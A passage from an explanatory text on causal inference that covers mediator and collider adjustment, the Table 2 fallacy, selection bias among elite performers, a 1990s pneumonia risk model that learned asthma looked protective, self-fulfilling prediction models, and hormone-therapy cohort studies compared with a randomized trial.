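Adjusting for birth weight can also mislead when birth weight is a mediator, meaning that smoking raises the risk of death by lowering birth weight. Suppose there is no defect, and low weight itself raises the risk of death from 1% to 11%. If 30% of smokers' babies and 20% of non-smokers' babies have low weight, then 4% and 3% die, the same as before. Within each weight group, smokers' and non-smokers' babies have the same risk of death, so adjusting for weight hides the effect of smoking. Fragment size after a kidney operation caused the same problem in the imaginary version of that study.

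Adjusting for birth weight is a legitimate way to find out whether smoking does harm other than by lowering birth weight, but an adjusted effect of zero does not mean that smoking has no effect overall. In the 1991 US records, the drop from 1.55 to 1.05 after adjustment might suggest that low weight accounts for nearly all of the harm. That conclusion holds only if weight and death have no unrecorded common cause, and the 0.79 among light babies is a reason to suspect that they have one.

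Adjusting for everything that came before the treatment and nothing that came after usually works, but not always. Suppose an analyst is studying whether leaving school early causes diabetes, and knows whether each person's mother had the disease. Half of the families are poor, and half of the mothers carry a risky gene, independently of income. A mother gets diabetes if she is poor or has the gene. Her child leaves school early only if the family is poor, and gets diabetes only if the mother has the gene.

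Leaving school early has no effect on diabetes in this example, and the raw data correctly show none: half of the early leavers and half of the others become ill. But among people whose mothers had diabetes, half of the early leavers and all of the others become ill, because a diabetic mother who was not poor must have had the gene. Adjusting for the mother's diabetes therefore makes leaving school early look protective, even though her illness came first. The four arrows in the graph form an M when poverty and the gene are drawn at the top, with schooling, the mother's diabetes and the child's diabetes below them.

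With realistic numbers, the bias from an M-shape is often small because it passes through four arrows. In a linear model where each arrow corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, adjusting for the middle variable creates a correlation of only about −0.008 between treatment and outcome. Leaving out a confounder with two arrows of the same strength creates a correlation of 0.09. An analyst who is unsure whether a variable recorded before the treatment is a confounder or the middle of an M therefore usually does less harm by adjusting for it. This reasoning does not apply to birth weight, because it is a consequence of smoking.

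### One regression, several questions

A set of variables that is right for estimating one effect can be wrong for estimating the others in the same model. Medical papers often describe the participants in their first table and list the coefficients of a regression in their second. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named a common mistake after the second table. For example, in a regression of Y on X and Z, where Z is the only confounder, the coefficient of X estimates the effect of X on Y. The fallacy, as DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy* explains it, is the belief that the coefficient of Z also estimates the effect of Z on Y.

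Westreich and Greenland take as their example a study of whether infection with HIV raises the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. Age and smoking affect both HIV status and stroke, and age also affects smoking. The analyst fits one model:

log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

Adjusting for age and smoking removes the confounding, so β₁ is the total effect of HIV at a given age and level of smoking. The coefficient β₂ is a direct effect of smoking, meaning the part that does not pass through the variables held fixed. Because the model holds HIV fixed, β₂ leaves out any harm that smoking does by making HIV infection more likely. Similarly, β₃ leaves out whatever age does through smoking and HIV. Readers who see the three coefficients in one column tend to interpret them all as total effects.

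Now suppose that something unrecorded, U, affects both smoking and stroke. The estimate of β₁ is still correct, because U is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model includes. But β₂ now mixes the effect of smoking with that of U. β₃ is also wrong, because smoking is a collider between age and U, and holding it fixed makes age and U vary together. The analyst cannot solve this by dropping smoking, because smoking is a confounder that the model must adjust for to estimate the effect of HIV.

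The same problem affects interaction terms, which let the effect of HIV vary with smoking. If U is what makes HIV more dangerous for some people, HIV will appear to do more harm to smokers, even though giving up smoking would not reduce that harm. Westreich and Greenland recommend fitting a separate model for each total effect of interest and labelling direct effects as such. Five years later, *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* illustrated the problem with nearly three million Californian births and described the fallacy as still common.

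### Smoking at a fixed birth weight

A more basic objection to comparing light babies is that the effect of smoking at a fixed birth weight may not be well defined. A woman can give up smoking, but her baby's weight may then change, and nobody knows how to set it back. A baby may weigh 2,300 g because it was born early, grew slowly or was ill, and these causes have different consequences for its survival. "Setting" the weight is therefore as ambiguous as setting someone's obesity.

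Researchers have tried to make the question precise by defining two kinds of direct effect. A controlled direct effect compares smoking with not smoking when every baby has the same weight. A natural direct effect makes the same comparison when each baby has the weight it would have had if its mother had not smoked. The smoking half of that comparison therefore requires the mother to smoke and the baby to have the weight it would have had if she had not. Critics object that no randomized experiment could, even in principle, estimate a natural direct effect using only assumptions that its design guarantees.

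Daniel and colleagues accept this point about natural direct effects but report that most researchers in their field consider the questions important enough to study anyway. They say a hypothetical action needs to be specific but need not be feasible. It should also be non-invasive, which for birth weight would mean that setting a baby's weight to 2,300 g changes nothing for a baby who already weighs that much. This is a reasonable defence of asking about mechanisms, but it does not justify the regression on smoking and weight, because estimating either kind of direct effect requires accounting for the common causes of weight and death. In the invented population, the direct effect of smoking is +1 point, but the regression that leaves out the defect gives −17 points.

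We can also make the question precise by asking about the babies who would be light whether or not their mothers smoked. These are the babies with the defect, and smoking raises their risk from 21% to 22%. This question doesn't involve changing a baby's weight, but nobody can tell from real records which babies are in this group.

### Selection into the data

An analyst can condition on a collider without putting it into a model, by having data only on cases with certain values of it. For example, a model trained on the records of a ward for low-weight newborns could make smoking look protective even if weight is not one of its features. This is a form of selection bias, and leaving out a variable cannot fix it because the dataset does not include the heavier babies.

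This problem is central to a recent dispute about talent. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, chess players and composers. Among young people and adults below the elite, doing well early and practising a lot in one discipline generally go with better performance later. But among adults at the highest levels, the very best had tended to progress more slowly at first than those just below them, and to practise less in their own discipline and more in others. They conclude that existing theories cannot adequately explain this and suggest new ones.

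Michel Nivard, a critic of the review, replied that selection alone could produce the negative relationship. In a passage reproduced in the Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (Punditokraterne, 2025), he argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population and that looking only at the elite reverses the sign. People can reach the elite through early ability or through other advantages, so those who got there after a slow start must have had more of the other advantages. If those advantages also matter more than early ability for rising from the elite to the very top, slow starters will be more likely to get there, even though a faster start would have helped each of them.

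The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports this with simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time. The patterns depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researchers define the elite. A reversal among champions is therefore weak evidence that they took a different route to excellence, although the route may still differ between levels.

Güllich and colleagues' other main finding is that early and later stars are mostly different people. This is a description and does not depend on comparing members of the elite with one another. They report that 82% of international-level junior athletes do not reach that level as seniors, but the 18% who do is surely a far higher success rate than that of juniors in general. A youth academy chooses among all its applicants, not only future champions, so it needs figures from the wider group to predict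 who will succeed. The records of champions cannot establish whether a child would do better with less specialized training, because that is a question about the effect of an action.

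## Pneumonia and asthma: a risk model trained on treated patients

Hospital records show how patients fared with the care they received, so a model trained on those records learns the results of that care, even if no feature describes it. A well-known example is a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. More than 900,000 Americans were being hospitalized with pneumonia each year, and the researchers wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable.

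*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learns if-then rules. The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom died. For each patient, the researchers used 46 findings from the start of the stay, such as age, blood pressure and a history of asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

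The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among the patients a model labelled low-risk. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) shows why overall accuracy was a poor guide to this. The most accurate version of the rule learner classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but it labelled almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. A version that met the doctors' target classified only 45% correctly. It labelled 1,521 patients low-risk, of whom 15 died. All eight methods did about equally well by the doctors' standard. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each method rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

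Later accounts usually compare the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients. The larger gap that people often quote, 0.86 against 0.77, comes from a different dataset of 2,287 patients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used that dataset to predict death, severe complications or an emergency admission to intensive care. Part of the gap may be a chance result of the variable selection, because logistic regression had scored 0.83 with fewer training cases.

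The rule learner found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the neural network, writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team asked its doctors about this. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Their explanation, based on judgement rather than a study, was that asthmatics probably noticed breathing trouble early and sought help sooner, and that hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care.

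If the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the network had almost certainly found it too. The team could have corrected the network for asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthmatics, but nobody could see what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment, and the network would then have recommended sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but had a visible weight for asthma that they could change.

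### What the asthma rule left out

In those hospitals, asthma may have lowered a pneumonia patient's chance of dying, although people often call the correlation spurious. If the doctors were right, asthma led to faster and more intensive care, and that care saved lives. Care would be a mediator between asthma and death, which could explain the pattern without a confounder. A perfect estimate of the effect of asthma on death, with hospital practice unchanged, would then agree with the rule.

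The pattern could also come from selection, because the dataset contained only patients admitted to hospital. If doctors admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia but admitted others only when they were very ill, the asthmatics in the data would have been less ill on average when admitted than the other patients.

Under either explanation, the mistake would be to use risk under existing care to decide who should get that care. For each patient, the models estimated P(death | features) among people in hospital. The decision needed P(death | features, do(send home)). Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be:

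| | Patients | Die with current hospital care | Die if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | 5% | 20% |
| No asthma | 900 | 8% | 10% |

If every patient stayed in hospital, we would expect 77 deaths. Suppose the hospital has to free 100 beds and sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk. A model trained on its records correctly predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and 8% for everyone else, so the hospital sends the asthmatics home and 92 patients die. If it had instead sent home 100 patients without asthma, 79 would have died.

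To save the most lives with a fixed number of beds, the hospital needs to know the difference between each patient's risk of death at home and in hospital, not just the risk at home. A patient with terminal cancer might have a 60% risk of death both at home and in hospital, so a bed would not improve their chance of survival. In the table, the difference is 15 percentage points for asthmatics and 2 for the others.

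Including some patients who stayed at home would not solve the problem if the model ignored where each patient got treatment. Its output for any patient would be an average over the treatments that similar patients had received:

P(death | x) = Σ_t P(t | x) P(death | x, t)

If one asthmatic in ten had stayed at home, for reasons unrelated to how ill they were, the average risk for asthmatics would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Asthmatics as a group would still appear safer than everyone else.

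### The assumption behind sending patients home

Cooper and colleagues knew about this weakness. They wrote in 1997 that using the models required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. In the invented table, this assumption is roughly right for patients without asthma and badly wrong for asthmatics. The data included nobody treated at home, so there was no overlap and the assumption could not be tested. Without it, the death rate at home could be anything from 0% to 100%.

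Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have provided the missing figures, but the researchers considered it unethical because some very ill people would have been sent home. Researchers could limit a trial to patients whose doctors were undecided, but they would learn little about asthmatics if doctors were admitting them without hesitation.

The dataset in the 2005 study included patients treated at home. Using 686 test patients, Cooper and colleagues estimated what would happen if doctors followed the network's advice. The network would have sent 394 of them home, of whom five (1.3%) died or had another dire outcome. The researchers estimated that the drop in hospital admissions would save about $1.5 billion a year nationally. However, 132 of the 394 had actually been treated in hospital, and the calculation assumes that they would have fared the same at home. If five more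 of them had done badly there, the rate would have doubled. The researchers stated this assumption and called their results preliminary. They also argued that the assumption was more plausible for patients at such low risk, and that the network took many other differences between patients into account.

With logistic regression, the team could edit the asthma weight to prevent one foreseeable mistake. But the new weight comes from medical judgement and cannot be checked against the records. Caruana also warns that deleting asthma and similar variables from the data does not solve the problem, because other recorded features, such as wheezing, could partly stand in for asthma.

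Caruana and colleagues later trained a more transparent model on the same 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients too got earlier or more aggressive care. A transparent model makes it possible to notice such patterns, but mainly when they contradict what doctors already believe. If hospital treatment only makes a dangerous condition look less dangerous, the curve will still slope in the expected direction and may go unnoticed.

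### Harmful models that stay accurate

If a hospital had sent asthmatics home, their death rate would have risen and the model's predictions for them would have become visibly wrong. But van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe models that harm patients yet score as well as before, or better, once in use.

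The setup has a feature X, a treatment and an outcome Y, each of which is yes-or-no. Before the model exists, doctors treat either everyone or nobody. Researchers train a model on the resulting records to estimate P(Y = 1 | X = x). Doctors then treat only patients whose predicted probability is above some threshold. The threshold falls between the predictions for the X = 0 and X = 1 groups, so treatment changes for only one of them. The model is harmful if that group's outcomes get worse. It is self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it.

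Their main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients because of its side effects. It keeps the treatment for patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are the ones with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose that half the patients have each kind of tumour, and that their chances of surviving six months are as follows (the numbers are invented):

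| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| With radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Without radiotherapy | 60% | 20% |

When everyone gets radiotherapy, half of all patients survive and the model's AUC is 0.60. When only those with slow-growing tumours get it, 40% survive and the AUC rises to 0.71. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because withdrawing treatment from the patients it helped widened the survival gap between those with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours.

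In this setup, the change in AUC and the old policy are enough to determine whether the model did harm. If AUC rises, the gap between the groups has widened, either because the group with the better outlook improved or because the group with the worse outlook deteriorated. The old policy shows which group's treatment changed.

| Who got treatment before | Who gets it with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
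|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Patients with a poor outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody | Patients with a poor outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |

The effect on patients depends on whether the treatment works for the group that gains or loses it, not on the model's accuracy on historical data. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good outlook, and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of a good outcome, the model's AUC cannot fall. If a hospital that gave everyone an effective treatment starts rationing it this way, the AUC will hold steady or rise while the patients who lose the treatment do worse.

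The pneumonia example belongs in the third row, because every patient in the data was in hospital and the model would have reserved beds for those with a poor outlook. With the invented numbers above, sending all the asthmatics home would lower the AUC from 0.52 to 0.44. Monitoring could detect this, but only after the extra deaths. Retraining on the new records would not fix the problem for long if the model still ignored treatment. The retrained model would predict a 20% death rate for asthmatics and recommend admitting them. Their death rate would then fall to 5%, and a model retrained on those records would recommend sending them home again.

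Calibration is another common check on a risk model. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 10% risk, 10% have the outcome, and likewise for every other number it produces. Suppose the model is calibrated on the old records. Its output for group x is then the group's actual rate under the old policy, π₀. To remain calibrated, it must also equal the rate under the new policy, π_f, where each π(x) is 1 if the group gets treatment and 0 if it does not. The difference between the two rates is

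(π_f(x) − π₀(x)) × (P(Y = 1 | x, do(treat)) − P(Y = 1 | x, do(not treat)))

This is zero only if the group's treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the group. So a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the outcome it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

That conclusion is too strong when the aim is something other than improving the predicted outcome. The pneumonia project aimed to send low-risk patients home without increasing deaths among them. If it had succeeded completely, the predictions of death would have stayed calibrated while hospitals saved money and patients recovered at home. Stable calibration would have been a good result for this project, although for a model meant to save lives it would mean that none had been saved.

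The formal results cover only one binary feature and a past policy that treated everyone alike, so the table is not a general test for real hospitals. The warning about monitoring still matters, because van Amsterdam and colleagues report that American and European medical regulators plan to monitor AI software mostly by its predictive performance.

### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

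Including the treatment as a feature and comparing the model's output with and without it can still give a misleading estimate of the treatment's effect. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a heart disease model developed from the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the entry for medication to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. This is unlikely to mean that she should stop taking the medication. Earlier high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, probably led people to start the medication and also raised their risk, making it a confounder.

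A model trained only on patients who had one treatment has the same weakness, because doctors chose those patients for it. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 prediction studies of a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had been put on the machine, although the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start using it.

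They recommend that developers first specify the decision that a model should support, then estimate the risk under each option. A pneumonia model might estimate a patient's risk of death within 30 days if they go home with antibiotics, and the same risk if they enter hospital. Let x be the features that a doctor enters and z the other variables needed to remove confounding. If x and z together are enough for adjustment, the risk under treatment t is

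P(death | x, do(t)) = Σ_z P(death | t, x, z) P(z | x)

This is the adjustment formula from the kidney stone example, applied within a group of similar patients. In practice, an analyst can fit a model of death given t, x and z, set t to the treatment of interest, and average the predictions over z. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls this G-computation and lists it alongside weighting methods like the one used for kidney stones.

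Predicting how a patient would fare under a particular treatment takes more data than an ordinary prediction. Developers need records of the confounders, which may change during treatment, and of when each patient started and stopped the treatment. They also cannot check the predictions simply by comparing them with new patients' outcomes, because many of those patients will have had a different treatment. Data from a randomized trial avoid the confounding, but trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. None of these methods could have worked on the 1990s dataset, because it contained nobody treated at home.

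Even a good estimate of risk under each treatment does not show how doctors will use it. To find out, researchers can give the model to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals, let the others carry on as before, and compare outcomes for all the patients in both groups. Cooper et al. suggested this in 1997, and van Geloven et al. and van Amsterdam et al. also recommend it. The 2005 pneumonia study cites a controlled trial of this general kind with 1,743 patients, in which giving clinicians a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. An ordinary risk model can therefore improve decisions, especially if doctors can overrule it, but its accuracy on old records does not show that it will.

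Recent guidance is moving in this direction. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, from a study group of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, argues that models for clinical decisions must support a specific action and remain valid when care changes. A prediction for a stated treatment can more easily remain valid than a prediction under usual care, because a change in how often doctors choose a treatment does not by itself change the treatment's results. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review, advises against treating prognostic models as validated tools for choosing a therapy. Van Geloven and colleagues want the standard checklists for reporting and appraising prediction models to require a description of the role of treatment.

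### Decisions that need only a prediction

In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) respond to an article that called non-causal prediction models potentially futile or harmful. They describe this conclusion as "overstated and misleading", and point out that a clinical prediction model aims only to estimate a person's probability of an outcome.

For some decisions that probability is enough. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors pointed out in 2015 that someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only how likely it is to rain, while someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

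The difference is whether the action changes the predicted outcome. Suppose that u(a, y) is the value of taking action a when the outcome turns out to be y. The expected value of the action for a case with features x is

Σ_y u(a, y) P(y | x, do(a))

If the action has no effect on the outcome, P(y | x, do(a)) equals P(y | x) for every action, so a single prediction is enough to compare them all. For example, a rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. A prediction is also enough for a hospital estimating how many intensive care beds it will need next winter if it keeps treating patients as it does now.

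Caruana makes the same point about the pneumonia model. An insurer that wants to know how much money to set aside should use a model in which asthmatics have a lower risk of death, because under existing care they do. Changing the asthma weight would make the insurer's forecasts worse. The same weight is dangerous in a model that decides who gets a hospital bed. (If the insurer's prices affected whether people sought treatment, its decision would change the outcome too.)

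In other decisions, the action changes the outcome, but we know from other evidence by how much. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that prediction can be sufficient when an institution knows enough to work out the costs and benefits of the alternatives. Suppose trials have shown that statins, which lower cholesterol, cut everyone's risk of heart disease by a quarter. The people with the highest untreated risk then gain the most, and a doctor can use a risk model to find them.

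The model still has to predict the untreated risk. Van Geloven and colleagues note that QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, did not account for people in its data who started taking them during the study. If 30% of people with an untreated risk of 20% did so, and statins cut their risk by a quarter, the recorded risk would be 18.5%. That is a fairly small error for choosing whom to treat. In the invented pneumonia example, the recorded risk is 5% for asthmatics whose risk at home is 20%, because all of them got the treatment and it was very effective.

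## Hormone therapy and heart disease: cohort studies against a randomized trial

After menopause the ovaries make much less estrogen, and doctors have long prescribed hormones to relieve menopausal symptoms. By the early 1990s, many doctors also believed that hormones prevented heart attacks. About 14 million American women were then taking one of two common regimens, according to *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research* (Prentice, 2008). Women who had had a hysterectomy took estrogen alone, and others took estrogen plus progestin, a hormone that protects the lining of the womb.

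The belief came mostly from cohort studies, in which researchers follow a group of people for years and record what they do and what happens to them. According to the journalist Gary Taubes (2007), one of the largest, the Nurses' Health Study, reported in 1985 that heart attacks were about a third as common in estrogen users as in women who had never used it.

*A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) reports a fuller analysis. The study had enrolled 121,700 nurses in 1976 and sent them a questionnaire every two years. Among the 70,533 who were past menopause and free of heart disease, 1,258 had a heart attack or died of coronary disease over the next 20 years. The ratios below give the risk for current hormone users relative to women who had never used hormones.

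| Adjusted for | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.54 |
| Also smoking, weight, blood pressure, diabetes, cholesterol, age at menopause, parents' early heart attacks | 0.61 |
| Also diet, vitamins, aspirin, exercise | 0.64 |

The Women's Health Initiative, a research programme funded by the US government, tested the same pills in a randomized trial. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) describes the trial's 16,608 women, aged 50 to 79, with an average age of 63. Researchers randomly assigned 8,506 to a daily tablet of estrogen plus progestin and 8,102 to an identical-looking placebo. At the start, the two groups were nearly the same in age, weight, smoking and medical history. The trial's safety board stopped it after about five years instead of the planned eight and a half,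 because the harms, including breast cancer, outweighed the benefits.

The final heart results are in Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003), *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*. There were 39 cases a year per 10,000 women on hormones and 33 per 10,000 on placebo. Here are both studies' results for estrogen plus progestin, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Nurses' Health Study | Randomized trial |
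|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 0.64 (0.49–0.85) | 1.24 (1.00–1.54) |
| Stroke | 1.45 (1.10–1.92) | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) |

The trial's evidence that hormones cause heart disease is fairly weak. The lower end of its confidence interval is 1.00, or 0.97 after a correction for the repeated checks during the trial. But both values are well above 0.64, so the trial is strong evidence against the large benefit that doctors expected.

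### Healthy users

The usual explanation is that women who chose hormones were healthier to begin with. They tended to see a doctor regularly, and may have been richer and taken better care of themselves. If wealth and habits affect both hormone use and heart disease, they open a back-door path between the two. Adjusting for smoking and weight blocks only the part of that path that runs through those two variables. Grodstein and colleagues did not adjust for income or education.

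The researchers had considered this objection. All the participants were registered nurses with medical knowledge and access to care, and the researchers had found few large differences in diet, exercise or screening between users and non-users. The results hardly changed when they looked only at women who saw a doctor regularly, or only at women with no risk factors for heart disease. These checks were reasonable, but they could test only for recorded differences.

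The healthy-user account doesn't easily explain the stroke results. Money and good habits should also protect against strokes, but the cohort and the trial both found about 40% more strokes in women taking the combined pills. Confounding strong enough to turn a 24% increase in heart disease into a 36% reduction would probably also have hidden some of the increase in strokes.

### Counting women from the day they start

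The cohort and the trial also compared different groups. The trial followed women from the day it assigned them to hormones or placebo. The cohort compared women who were taking hormones when they filled in a questionnaire with women who had never taken them. About 85% of the users' follow-up time came from women who had already been on hormones for at least two years. These women had tolerated hormones and stayed free of heart disease, so the group left out anyone who had a heart attack soon after starting. Epidemiologists call this prevalent-user bias.

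In the trial, the risk was highest in the first year, when women on hormones had 1.81 times as much heart disease as those on placebo. The nurses' questionnaires were badly suited to detecting this early risk. Prentice points out that a woman who started hormones between two questionnaires counted as a non-user until the next one, so if she had a heart attack before then, it was counted as a non-user's.

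In an invented example, 10,000 women start hormones a year before a study's next questionnaire, and 10,000 similar women never take them. Without hormones, 30 in 10,000 women have a heart attack each year. Hormones raise this to 54 in the first year and have no effect afterwards. Over three years the starters have 114 heart attacks and the others 90, a ratio of 1.27. But if the study counts the starters as non-users until the questionnaire, it records 144 heart attacks in 40,000 woman-years of non-use and 60 in 20,000 woman-years of use. The ratio of the rates is then 0.83, so a harmful drug looks protective even though the two groups of women were equally healthy.

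Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the nurses' records as a series of trials. For each two-year period, they identified the women who would have qualified for a trial like the Women's Health Initiative. They compared those who started estrogen plus progestin in that period with those who did not, keeping each woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped the hormones. A woman could be counted in up to eight of these imitation trials. The researchers also used the records more fully to estimate when each woman had started.

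| | Starters against non-starters |
|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |
| Women within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) |
| Women further from menopause | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) |

The new analysis used the same cohort and no new data on the nurses' income, yet the apparent protection disappeared. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the new result as an increase in risk similar to the trial's, but that is true only of the first two years.

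The trial's figure of 1.24 is 1.9 times the cohort's original 0.64. Changing the comparison raised the cohort's figure to 0.96, which roughly accounts for a factor of 1.5 and leaves a factor of 1.3. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how long the studies followed the women and how long after menopause the women started therapy. Chance, wealth and habits could also account for some of the remainder.

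This does not cleanly separate confounding from the choice of comparison. Women who keep taking a pill for years are probably more careful about their health than women who have just started, so comparing starters with non-starters may also have reduced the healthy-user effect.

A second cohort gave similar results. The Women's Health Initiative also followed women who did not join its trials, and *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (2005) compared 53,054 of them with the trial's participants. After adjustment for confounders, hormone users in the cohort still had much less heart disease than those in the trial. The cohort and trial results agreed closely once the analysis accounted for the time since each woman started hormones. For stroke, a gap of roughly 30% remained, which Prentice takes as a sign of residual bias.

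### What is still disputed

Researchers disagree about whether hormones are safer, or even protective, for women who start soon after menopause. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, traces this "timing hypothesis" to later analyses of subgroups in the trial. The nurses' data show a similar pattern, with hazard ratios of 0.84 for women close to menopause and 1.12 for the others, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if timing had no effect. Prentice notes that the trial showed no such pattern when it was compared with the re-analysis, and he asks whether anyone would have noticed the early rise in heart disease without the trial.

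Observational studies have kept producing more favourable results than trials. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* pooled 26 trials and 47 observational studies published between 2000 and 2019. Hormone users had 21% fewer heart attacks in the observational studies and 14% more strokes in the trials. The women in the trials were older and had more existing illness, so the results could differ even if both kinds of study were unbiased.

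Since 2025, American regulators have taken a more favourable view of hormones. RAPS's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies* reports that a panel convened by the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dismissed the 2002 study in July 2025. That November, the US health department announced that the FDA would start removing boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, from hormone products. In February 2026 the FDA approved new labels for six products, removing heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning. It did the same for three estrogen patches in October. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) notes that warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere on those labels.

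According to *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the case for the change is that the trial's participants were 63 on average and took a formulation that doctors now seldom prescribe. The FDA advises women to start hormone therapy before 60 or within ten years of menopause. The differences in age and formulation are a reasonable objection to applying the trial's average result to a woman of 51 who uses a patch. But a third of the participants were in their fifties, and the evidence that younger women respond differently is much less certain than the trial's overall result.

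Swain (2026), in *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk*, reports on a long-term study in which hormones did not raise the risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death in women aged 45 to 59. That supports a milder warning, but not the earlier claim that healthy women should take hormones to protect their hearts.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

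Suppose the cohort's only problem had been an unrecorded confounder. Without further assumptions, the data would give only a range of effects that includes zero, as in the kidney stone example. Analysts can narrow this range in several ways, each with drawbacks.

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong the hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. Let a be the number of times more common the confounder is in one group than in the other, and b the number of times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. The most that it can distort a risk ratio is a factor of

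B = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and the statistician Peng Ding proposed reporting the value at which a and b are equal and B is just large enough to explain the whole association. They called it the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. The nurses' ratio of 0.64 for estrogen plus progestin becomes 1.56, which gives an E-value of 2.5. The end of the confidence interval nearest to 1 is 0.85, which gives an E-value of 1.6. If a and b are equal, a confounder would need both to be 3.3 to turn 0.64 into the trial's 1.24.

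Poverty, for example, would have to be 2.5 times as common among non-users as among users and multiply the risk of heart disease by 2.5, apart from its effects through smoking, weight and the other recorded variables. That would be enough only in the extreme case where every non-user and 40% of users were poor. If half of non-users and a fifth of users were poor, the ratio for a drug with no effect would be 0.74.

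Adjusting for smoking, weight and the other main recorded risk factors moved the nurses' ratio from 0.54 to 0.61, a factor of 1.13, whereas the hidden confounder would have to produce a factor of 1.56. In 2000 an analyst might have concluded from this that hidden confounding alone was unlikely to explain the result. That may well have been right, but hormones still did not protect the heart. The E-value covers only confounding, so it could not have revealed the bias from counting women who had early heart attacks as non-users. It also gives no corrected estimate of the effect.

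### Instruments

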